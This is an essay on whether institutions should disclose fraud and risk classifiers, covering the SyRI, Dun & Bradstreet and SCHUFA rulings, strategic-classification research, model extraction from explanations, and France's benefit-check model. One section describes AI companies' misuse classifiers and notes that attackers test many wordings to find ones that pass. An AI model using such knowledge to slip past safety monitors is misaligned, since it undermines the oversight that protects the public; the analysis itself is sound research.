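Several civil rights groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The State told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, and that its indicators had proved effective in practice. It refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators, even to the court, because citizens could then adjust their conduct. The public record contained only a few examples, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, or a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles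 in a short time.

The judges therefore could not tell whether the State had described its system correctly. They could not see how anyone had validated the indicators, or how a person could defend herself against a risk report. They also could not judge the risk of discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a danger that the system would make links based on low income or an immigrant background. Analysts checked the hits, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

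The State's argument explains why it would hide the indicators from residents of those districts, but not why it hid them from three judges, who were unlikely to use them to avoid being flagged. By withholding the model from everyone, the State lost the chance to prove that its safeguards worked.

The ruling was otherwise quite favourable to the government. The court accepted fighting fraud as a compelling purpose, held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, and declined to order the State to disclose the models. It objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". Independent review of the indicators before each project might have been such a safeguard. SyRI had only an advisory group, whose members represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and general monitoring afterwards by the data protection authority.

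It's uncertain whether independent review alone would have saved the scheme, because the court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an overall check on whether each project needed it. The State did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Other agencies have continued to cite the same fear of gaming. France's family-benefits agency did so when it refused to publish its model. The Hague court did not have to decide whether secrecy prevents gaming.

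### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a person must be told

The EU's leading case on trade secrets in scoring is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing.

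CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not provided it. The agency provided nothing further, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

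The EU court chose a different standard, holding that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

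The court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it. For the invented benefit claim, the full formula would be "−3.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.1, which gives 52.5%". A statistician could check it in a minute, but most claimants could not tell from it that the agency had objected to their address. "We selected your claim mainly because two other claims use your address" would tell them much more. A short table of points with a sentence about each might also satisfy the court, since it objected to complex formulas given alone.

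The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual as an explanation. This protects claimants less than it seems to, because a counterfactual can be true and easy to understand but give an honest claimant nothing to contest. In the invented claim, for example, the counterfactual is that a slightly less round income would have changed the result. The court said only that a judge "could" find such an explanation sufficient, so a judge can also ask for the main reason.

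An explanation can also be false, which was the Vienna court's main worry. The score CK received did not match the assessment that had led the phone company to refuse her the contract. The EU court answered that she was entitled to see the profile the company had used, and that the agency had to explain why the two results differed. It did not require the agency to give her everything on the expert's list. She can check that her date of birth is right, but she can't verify that the agency used it as described, because that requires access to the model, which auditors need for the same reasons.

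#### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this argument, because it denied access to personal data, as a rule, where access would compromise a business secret. The EU court held that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part.

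Suppose a lender claims that its comparison groups are secret. The authority reads them and finds that the lender sorts applicants by postcode and age. It might let the lender keep the exact group boundaries secret, because a competitor could copy them, but order it to tell the applicant that her postcode counted against her. The same procedure works for the list of other people's scores that CK's expert wanted. An official can check CK's score against the list without showing CK anyone else's.

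Under the EU's trade secrets directive, anyone who learns a secret through a lawsuit over stolen secrets must keep it after the case ends, unless a final decision finds that it was never a trade secret or it becomes generally known in the industry. The directive also requires that at least one person from each side, along with their lawyers, have access to the confidential material. CK's case was of a different type, and the EU court did not promise people in her position the same access.

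According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the judgment is likely to raise questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and to give the authorities more work. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request for access, and the judgment doesn't specify what happens to that deadline while an authority studies the secret. CK's case suggests that delay can defeat the right of access. The EU court ruled more than five years after she won in Austria, and then sent the matter back to Vienna.

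The right CK used may also fail to cover people whom a classifier has flagged, because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing and a flag normally goes to an operator. The EU court narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender gives it a determining role. By the same logic, a benefit flag that caseworkers always confirm could count as an automated decision, but it probably doesn't if they examine each file and dismiss four flags in five. Oddly, careful human review can therefore deprive the flagged person of her right to an explanation under this article.

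Consumer credit law now avoids that result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even in part. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require a solely automated decision either, so it could help someone whose benefit a caseworker cuts after a flag. But an agency can argue that no benefit system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Many of a bank's fraud alerts also fall outside both rules.

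### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the EU ruling on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), a 2014 judgment of the same court had treated SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups as secret. People could learn that SCHUFA used something like logistic regression, but not how much each detail about them counted.

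The four claimants had received letters in 2023. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, each letter listed the person's stored data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to businesses in the previous twelve months. For each score, it gave the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, including past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings and combined them. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, and SCHUFA appealed.

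SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden for a new hearing. The federal court held that SCHUFA owes a detailed explanation only for scores that were decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a bank's refusal to lend. The Dresden court now has to check this for each score. The claimants also have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score was decisive, the bureau must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. If SCHUFA thinks a particular detail deserves protection, it must show that detail to the court under the EU ruling. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the 2023 letters would not be enough for anyone who has this right, and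 that the Dresden court must decide how much detail SCHUFA owes. It is not yet settled whether "past defaults counted most" would be enough or whether a claimant can ask for percentages.

The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A rejected customer can't see how the bank made its decision, and the bank and SCHUFA could each blame the other. Now the customer at first only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business turned them down soon afterwards. If a bank requests a score on Monday and refuses the loan on Wednesday, the court presumes that the score was the cause unless SCHUFA shows otherwise, for instance that the bank refused because the customer was on probation at work. Rijo notes that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

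SCHUFA calculates a "base score" only for consumers themselves. The court doubted that the right to an explanation covers this score, presumably because no business uses it to make decisions. Many people know only their base score. Like CK, they could receive a letter showing an excellent score and still be refused because of a different one.

In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the easier proof but objects to the timing, arguing that the court has turned a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. For example, someone who plans to rent a flat next spring can't find out how SCHUFA weighs her data until a landlord has turned her down.

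She is right about the drawback, although it is smaller for some errors than for others. Anyone can ask for their stored data at any time, without having suffered harm, and can have a wrongly recorded debt corrected before they lose a flat because of it. But the person affected can't discover an unfair weight in advance, so they depend on a supervisory authority or an auditor to look for it. The court's condition also follows fairly naturally from the GDPR, which ties this part of the right of access to automated decisions with significant effects.

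The dispute concerns a scoring method that SCHUFA has been replacing since spring 2026 with a score based on twelve published criteria. The change slightly weakens the case for secrecy, since it is hard to argue that disclosing criteria would ruin a credit bureau that chose to disclose them. The judgments still matter for other scoring companies because they interpret the GDPR. Germany has also added a provision on scoring to its data protection law, effective 20 November 2026, and courts will have to work out how it fits with the GDPR.

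### Britain's public register of algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government bodies to publish information before anyone asks, whereas the GDPR cases start with a person asking for an explanation. The standard covers central government departments and public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. They must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with people.

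A record has two tiers. Tier 1 briefly explains to general readers what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 is for specialists and covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data and type of model it uses, how well it performs, and what risks the organisation has identified. Tier 2 also describes human review and how people can appeal.

The invented benefit agency might state in tier 1 that software selects some claims and that a caseworker reviews each one. In tier 2, it would add that the software is a logistic model trained on past claims, and give its hit rate. A record can be complete without the weights or the threshold. It describes the tool in general, so a claimant can't learn from it whether the agency flagged her.

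The exemptions broadly follow those in Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which protects national security, law enforcement, personal data and commercial interests, among other things. An organisation can leave out sensitive details and publish the rest, so a risk of gaming may justify a gap in tier 2 but not the absence of a record. Under the Act, an organisation that relies on the exemptions for law enforcement or commercial interests must weigh the public interest in disclosure. This resembles the EU court's balancing, but the organisation does the first weighing itself. The standard is mandatory under government policy, not statute, so a citizen who finds no record can't sue under it to get one. She can make a freedom of information request and, if the organisation refuses, complain to the Information Commissioner.

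### Classifiers that flag misuse of AI models

AI companies also use classifiers, to detect people who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. They have an unusually strong argument that disclosure would help people game the system, because an attacker can try thousands of wordings in a day and see at once which ones get through. They still publish a good deal about how their classifiers are designed. In January 2026 Anthropic published a paper on an improved version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models. A program that needs little computing power screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and a stronger classifier examines those that look suspicious. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier detects cybersecurity topics and a reasoning model then judges the content.

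Neither company releases its classifiers, so outsiders can't run them on their own cases. The published figures also don't show what share of flags are correct, which is what a wrongly flagged user would most want to know. Anthropic reports that its system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 in every ten million exchanges. If 100 of those ten million exchanges were dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct, but if 4,000 were dangerous, up to 80% could be.

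Anthropic's transparency hub also reports the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. Successful appeals show that some bans were wrong, but many people never appeal, so the share of wrong bans could be much higher than these numbers suggest. The company could estimate that share by rechecking a random sample of bans, and it could publish the result without revealing to attackers what wording sets off a flag.

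## When disclosure helps people game the classifier

An attacker can repeatedly test wordings on an AI company's classifier, but most people encounter a benefit agency's or a bank's classifier only once or twice and may not know it exists. Institutions give the same reason for secrecy in both situations, that disclosure would help people game the classifier. In the SyRI case, the Dutch State used this reason to withhold the indicators even from the judges. Whether people would adapt to a disclosed rule depends on what they know, how much effort or money a change would take, and what they would gain from it. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies these conditions.

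### A published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if the gain outweighs the expense or effort. In the opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better, and uses the number of books to choose whom to admit. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. This doesn't make their children more able, so the number of books stops predicting success.

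A benefit agency could have the same problem. Suppose it flags claims that come with too few supporting documents, such as rent receipts and utility bills. Every wrong claim has nine documents or fewer and every correct claim has ten or more, with 100 claims at each number. Flagging claims with fewer than ten documents separates the two groups perfectly as long as nobody adapts. But an extra document costs €20 to obtain or forge, and avoiding a review is worth €70 to each claimant, so claimants will add at most three documents.

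If the agency publishes the threshold, claimants with wrong claims and seven, eight or nine documents add enough to reach ten, and 300 wrong claims escape review. The agency can respond by raising the threshold to 13. Reaching it would cost anyone with nine documents at least €80, so the agency catches every wrong claim again. But honest claimants with ten, eleven or twelve documents now have to pay €60, €40 or €20 to avoid a review. Researchers call this cost, €12,000 in total, the social burden.

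Some honest people can't afford to add documents. A hostel resident whose landlord ignores letters might spend €40 on each one, so it is only worth adding one. If she has ten or eleven documents, the agency will flag her.

Hardt and colleagues give a method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure. With books, for example, the cost of a change is the price difference between two states. For costs in general, they prove that even a fairly good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers' estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

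In the model, a better result is worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful for fraud. By escaping review, an honest claimant avoids some delay, while a fraudster may protect thousands of euros. If escaping review were worth €500 to the fraudster, it would be worth forging up to 24 documents, and the agency would have to raise the threshold to 34. Honest claimants would still add only three documents, so the agency would flag nearly every honest claimant. Since moving the threshold can't solve this problem, the agency needs an indicator that costs dishonest people more to change, or it has to keep this one secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

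### The price of secrecy

When people infer a secret rule, they usually get it slightly wrong. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the damage as the price of opacity:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here f is the institution's rule and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their belief, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the published rule.

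Suppose the agency sets the threshold at 13 but keeps it secret, and claimants conclude from their friends' experience that it is 12. They are wrong only about claims with exactly twelve documents, and there were originally just 100 of those. But this small mistake has a large effect because honest claimants with ten or eleven documents now also stop at twelve, where they think the threshold is, so the agency flags 300 correct claims.

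| Threshold | What claimants believe | Wrong claims that escape | Correct claims flagged | Spending by honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing, so nobody adapts | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| 10 | 10 (published) | 300 | 0 | €0 |
| 13 | 13 (published) | 0 | 0 | €12,000 |
| 13 | 12 | 0 | 300 | €6,000 |
| 13 | 14 | 0 | 100 | €12,000 |

Ghalme and colleagues also prove that secrecy must increase the overall error rate under a certain condition. Some people would get different results under the secret and published rules. Secrecy corrects a result only where the published rule was wrong, so the people it helps make up at most err(f, f), the published rule's error rate, of the population. It harms the rest of this group. Secrecy therefore causes more errors than it corrects whenever the group's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate. In the example, the published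 rule makes no errors, so one misled claimant is enough.

A simulation of borrowers' behaviour used data on 20,222 loans from the lending platform Prosper. Each borrower inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when samples were small, and by about four even with 4,096 results per borrower. With small samples, roughly half of creditworthy borrowers were refused loans they would have received under a published rule. One of these borrowers qualified without changing anything, but the platform had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and lost the loan.

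These results apply when an institution tightens its rule to resist gaming, as if everyone knew the rule, and then keeps it secret. They don't show that publication is always better. The first row of the table, where nobody adapts, is the best for everyone, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which the price of opacity is negative. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) mentions the opposite measure, a "price of transparency", which compares the designer's costs when users exploit an open algorithm with the costs when the algorithm is secret. An agency that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should estimate both prices.

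Secrecy can also make it harder for an institution to learn from its mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study an institution that updates its rule as it decides one case after another. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of earlier ones, much as students look at last year's admission scores. They therefore keep adapting to earlier versions of the rule after the institution has corrected it.

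In the worst case, this multiplies the institution's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the factor is ten. Under other conditions, the factor is the largest number of starting positions from which people can reach the same set of features. The proofs assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly, that the institution's method uses no randomness, and that the institution learns the truth after every decision. A benefit agency seldom learns the truth about claims it didn't flag. An ordinary agency might also make far fewer additional mistakes than in the worst case.

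### When people respond with useful effort

Publishing a rule can even make it more accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who wants to hire able workers and looks at two features. One, such as education, makes people more productive. The other is more common among able workers, but anyone who knows about it can imitate it very easily.

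While the rule is secret, able applicants stand out through the second feature without knowing what it is, so they have less reason to invest in education. After publication, weaker applicants copy the feature, so it no longer distinguishes the two groups, and able applicants have to study more to stand out. If studying is much easier for them than for others, the employer can separate the groups by education alone. If it is only slightly easier, both groups study more and the employer can't tell them apart, but it may still gain because everyone it hires is more productive.

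Wang and colleagues find that applicants would be better off with secrecy in most of the cases where the employer prefers publication. Their result also depends on having a feature worth improving, and on able people finding it easier to improve.

Some flags meet the first condition. Suppose an agency flags claims filed late at night and claims whose income details are more than three months old. If it publishes both indicators, people will file in the daytime, and the agency will learn nothing from the change. But many will also update their income, and each honest update can prevent an overpayment. Someone hiding income can enter a false figure just as easily, so publication helps with mistakes much more than with fraud. Publishing most signs of money laundering would not bring even that benefit.

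### Publishing part of a rule

An institution can also explain its rule with examples that don't show exactly where the threshold lies. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose releasing past cases with their results, but leaving out those close to the boundary. Suppose the agency keeps its threshold at ten documents and releases one flagged claim with eight and one cleared claim with twelve. Claimants can work out that the threshold is nine, ten, eleven or twelve, and may consider these equally likely. For a claimant with x documents who considers having x′ instead, the chance of being cleared rises by

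$$\frac{\min(x', x^+) - x}{x^+ - x^-}$$

where x⁻ is the number in the flagged example and x⁺ the number in the cleared one. A claimant with nine documents who adds three raises her chance by 3/4. That is worth €52.50 to her and costs €60, so she does nothing. If the agency also released a flagged claim with nine documents, the same three would guarantee success, and she would add them.

The method protects only against people who would gain a modest amount. For a fraudster who would gain €500, each extra document in this range is worth €125. The agency would have to leave a gap of at least 25 documents between its examples, and the examples would then explain very little.

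Yan and Zhang prove that leaving out more examples makes people less certain about the boundary, but only for a simple linear model, evenly spread cases and people who start out considering every such model equally likely. They also show that the result can fail when one of these conditions doesn't hold. In tests on credit-card data, leaving out a few examples usually helped, and leaving out many more added little. With small neural networks, some people who knew exactly how the institution had trained its model could still be nearly certain of success.

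Margin-distancing rules out counterfactual explanations because the smallest change that removes a flag, by definition, moves a case just to the classifier's boundary. It also leaves the people closest to that boundary with the fewest relevant examples, and Yan and Zhang found that this affected some groups more than others.

A newer proposal is to announce several possible rules, only one of which is real. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, compare this to an employer who says that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at only one have to decide whether preparing for the other is worth the effort. In an artificial test, a method that anticipated gaming was 88.4% accurate with one published rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. But in another test, adding possible rules first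 reduced the burden on qualified people and then increased it. Hiding only the threshold had a limited effect, equivalent to making changes somewhat harder.

Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people prepare for the worst, whereas Yan and Zhang assume that they weigh the odds. In the example with four possible thresholds, claimants who weigh the odds do nothing, and the agency makes no mistakes. Those who prepare for the worst all aim for twelve documents, so the 100 wrong claimants with nine documents escape and 200 honest ones pay for documents they didn't need. An agency that doesn't know how its claimants deal with uncertainty can't predict which will happen.

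### Little evidence from real institutions

Most of these findings come from proofs and simulations. The best field test is an experiment in Kenya that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones, and offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some learned more than others about how it did this.

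Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average. The researchers also built rules that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to change, which they measured by paying people to make more calls or receive fewer texts. Disclosure reduced the performance of these rules by only about 8%. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. It was also easier for people to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) have since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

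The participants were invited to game the app, earned cash if they succeeded and faced no penalty if they failed. The experiment therefore shows how far people can change such data, but not how many benefit claimants or money launderers would try when an investigator might be watching.

Björkegren and colleagues also cite two cases from anti-poverty programmes. After local officials in Colombia learned how a formula decided who was eligible, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another country, a census that asked about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report them by 16% in a later survey. Both cases show that people adapt when benefits depend on what is recorded on a form. But officials in Colombia knew the formula, so keeping it from the public would not have been enough. The lower survey figure doesn't show that anyone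 got rid of a television. Neither case shows what happens when an agency discloses the indicators behind a fraud flag.

An agency could test whether disclosure helps people game the classifier by first disclosing one indicator in a few regions. It could then fully check a random sample of claims there and elsewhere to see whether the indicator disappeared faster from wrong claims than from correct ones. A fall in the number of flags alone would be weak evidence of gaming, because honest people may also change their habits to avoid a review.

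### A test for each indicator

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The indicator is an imperfect stand-in for what the institution wants to know.
2. People can change it in a way that improves their result.
3. The change is worth its cost.
4. The change makes people look more deserving without making them so.

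These conditions raise three questions about a flag: whether the person can change the indicator, how much money or effort that would take, and whether the change would end the wrongdoing.

| Indicator | Can the person change it? | Cost | Does the change remove the wrongdoing? | Risk from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income declared as a round number | Yes | Almost none | No | High |
| Four incoming payments in two days | Yes | Some delay | No | High |
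| Address shared with other claims | Yes, by giving another address | A supply of usable addresses | Usually not | Moderate |
| Wages in tax records but missing from the claim | Yes, by declaring them | Lower benefit | Yes | Low, if declaring them is the easiest change |
| Age | No, except by using another identity | High for most people | No | Low |

The fourth row shows why an agency has to consider the easiest change for a dishonest person, not just the change it hopes for. A claimant can remove the mismatch by declaring her wages, but she could also ask her employer to pay in cash, and then the fraud continues. Cash pay may be easier to arrange for someone who works for a cousin than for a supermarket worker.

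The test applies to each indicator separately, so one risky indicator doesn't justify hiding all of them. Nobody can game a system's objective, training data or type of model, because, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, the institution alone chooses them. They also describe New York City's school admissions, where officials cite the risk of gaming as one reason for keeping the matching process secret. The process combines priority rules, which parents might conceivably exploit, with random lottery numbers, which they can't change.

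People gain little from learning one indicator if they don't know how it combines with the others. In the invented benefit model, a claimant with only a shared address and a round income stays below the threshold, so she has no reason to change either. She wouldn't know that from a list of indicators. Hiding an indicator also does little if it is already public. Canada's financial intelligence agency, for example, publishes many signs of money laundering, so a bank there gains little by hiding that it looks for them.

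Institutions have reasons to exaggerate the risk of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg note that secrecy can hide bias and poor design as well as deter gaming, so courts and regulators shouldn't accept claims about that risk without scrutiny. Significant gaming is usually possible only when the indicators are weak, so if an agency insists that publication would ruin its system, an overseer should ask how good the evidence behind its flags was. Cofone and Strandburg propose that an institution should have to justify itself or disclose more if its error rates differ greatly between groups.

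### One claimant or many

The test must consider who is likely to use the information. An ordinary claimant sees one decision about herself and perhaps a few about her friends, so even if she wanted to cheat, she couldn't easily tell whether her address or her bank account had caused the flag. An organised group that files hundreds of claims under different names can compare the results and notice what the flagged ones have in common.

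Keeping the indicators secret slows such a group down, but it disadvantages a single claimant much more. In the simulation with loan data, borrowers with few contacts likewise made the worst guesses. Secrecy also encourages people to pool what they know. Citizens in the OpenSCHUFA project tried to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula from donated data, and Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who worked together in online communities to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system in response.

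A fraud group takes a risk with each claim, because an investigator may visit one of its addresses after a flag. It also has to wait for an answer, and may learn nothing about the score from an ordinary review. This makes a benefit system harder to study than a website that returns a score in a second. The agency loses some of this advantage if it attaches a precise explanation to every decision.

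### How explanations reveal a model

An outsider who collects enough of a model's answers can build a copy of the model, then try out cases on the copy without the institution noticing. How many answers this takes depends on how precise they are.

| What each answer contains | Type of model | Number of answers in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Logistic model with d indicators | d + 1 |
| Gradient | Linear model | 1 |
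| Gradient and exact score | Two-layer neural network with h hidden units | Grows roughly as h log h |
| Exact score only | The same network with d inputs | About d times as many |
| Nearest counterfactual | Decision trees with sᵢ cut-off values for indicator i | At most 2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … − 1 |

The first row requires only school algebra, because each exact score gives one equation for the unknown weights and intercept. The invented benefit model has three indicators, so four suitable scores would reveal all three weights and the intercept. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that, across a range of logistic models, copies made from an average of 41 answers, and never more than 113, reproduced every decision tested.

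A gradient shows how fast the score changes as each indicator changes. In a linear model those rates are the weights, so one gradient reveals everything except the intercept. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved that two-layer networks can also be reconstructed from gradients, and found that gradients reduced the number of answers needed to copy image classifiers by orders of magnitude. Exact attributions can reveal just as much in a simple model. In the invented model, anyone who knew how common shared addresses are could calculate the weight of the shared-address indicator from its contribution.

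A counterfactual reveals a point on the classifier's boundary, whereas an ordinary decision shows only which side of it a case is on. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, prove that the nearest counterfactuals are enough to copy a model made of decision trees perfectly. This takes at most 2,661 answers for three indicators with ten cut-off values each, and up to about 2.1 million for ten indicators with three each, even though the total number of cut-off values is the same. An imperfect copy takes fewer answers. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) works out how a copy's error depends on the number of counterfactuals, and *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) develops a method for when there are only a few. The latter also notes that loan applicants could use a copy honestly, to estimate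 their chances without a formal application that might lower their credit score.

Coarse reasons contain much less information than precise scores. Saying only whether a case was flagged supplies at most one bit, the answer to a yes/no question. Naming one main reason out of eight supplies at most three bits, while a score with four decimal places can supply about 13. "We selected your claim mainly because of your address" can help a claimant find a mistake, but someone trying to copy the classifier would need a great many such explanations.

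Most of these counts are for an outsider who can invent any case and get an exact answer at once. Khouna and colleagues even let the outsider limit the range in which the system searches for a counterfactual. Benefit agencies don't normally offer anything like this, and an online calculator that did would be much riskier than letters about real decisions.

The most revealing explanation may also be the safest for honest people. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) warns that popular methods, which highlight features of a model, can lead people to make changes that harm them, and shows that counterfactuals don't mislead people in this way. A borrower who is told only that her income counted against her might take a second job and still not earn enough to qualify. A counterfactual would show her how much more she needs to earn.

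### What the defences cost honest people

An institution can round its scores, limit the number of answers or delay them. These defences also leave people who have no wish to cheat with less precise scores, fewer answers or longer waits.

If the agency reports scores only in bands of ten percentage points, an outsider gets a range from each answer instead of an exact equation and needs more answers. An honest claimant can no longer see small changes in her score. If the agency corrects her record and her score falls from 58% to 51%, her letter will show the same band, and she may think that nobody made the correction. For most people this is a small loss, as long as the agency still tells them the main reason and confirms any change to their data.

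Limits on queries are harder to target at attackers. Allowing one explanation for each real decision is enough for most claimants, but it prevents them from checking in advance whether a new job or address will get them flagged. A welfare adviser who asks about 40 clients may look like an attacker, while a group with 40 stolen identities can send 40 requests that seem unrelated. To catch the group, the agency would have to look for links between people who ask for reasons, which might make some honest claimants afraid to ask.

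Delayed disclosure serves the public better than the person flagged. Someone with a month to appeal can't use an explanation that arrives after six. Researchers can still learn a great deal from a retired model, such as whether it treated students or foreign nationals unfairly. How well delay prevents gaming also depends on how much the agency has changed the model in the meantime. If the new model keeps nine of the old one's ten indicators, publishing the old list reveals most of the current one.

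## What happened when France published its benefit-check model

On 15 January 2026, France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), published the source code for the new version of its benefit-check model, which went into service that month. CNAF had previously refused to release the code of a version in use. The agency heads 101 local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households, and inspectors use the model to choose some of the households they check.

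### From refusal to release

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had asked for the code of the earlier 2018 model. CNAF refused, and in December 2022 the commission that rules on access to administrative documents sided with CNAF. Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh explains the legal ground in *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 court brief for the organisations now suing CNAF. French law exempts documents whose release could hamper the search for offences, and the commission thought the exemption applied because the model might uncover fraud. The group received only parts of older versions.

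That ground does not fit well with the model's purpose. CNAF told the same commission in a letter that the model aimed to detect situations likely to lead to overpayments (quoted in the court application that Amnesty International published in English, 2024). Most overpayments are mistakes. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the technical note that accompanied the code, only 7% of the checks the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

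CNAF rebuilt the model in 2025 because the old one relied on data from 2015 to 2017 and took no account of later benefit reforms. It also set up an ethics committee, whose members asked for a clear public explanation. Neither the note nor the press kit, CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), explains why CNAF no longer worried that publishing the model would help fraudsters. One likely reason is that the new model uses less data that they could manipulate. Older versions counted e-mails and visits to the agency's website, which anyone can easily change. CNAF left out nearly all such data from the new model, though it gave ethical reasons for this.

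The new policy did not cover the old model. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh noted in *Mémoire en observations* on 30 January that CNAF had filed a brief five days after the release that still defended the secrecy of the 2018 code. La Quadrature du Net had requested that code again two days earlier and was waiting for an answer. Anyone the old model flagged between late 2019 and the end of 2025 therefore still couldn't look up how it had scored them.

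### How the model works

The model is a logistic regression, like the invented benefit model with three indicators. It estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid a total of at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF trained it on about 12,000 files from two yearly rounds of random checks, which avoids the selective labels problem. Of these files, 18% had such an overpayment.

The model isn't designed to find underpayments, although they account for a quarter of the money that checks correct. CNAF says this is because underpayments usually get corrected anyway. After two years, only 10% of them remain uncorrected, compared with 60% of overpayments.

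To choose the variables, CNAF removed sensitive ones unless benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It dropped gender and address but kept the presence of older children, because some benefits stop at a certain age. It dropped nationality even though the rules differ for foreigners. It then used statistical tests to narrow the list. CNAF has frozen the resulting model for several years, so the outcomes of new checks don't feed back into the scores.

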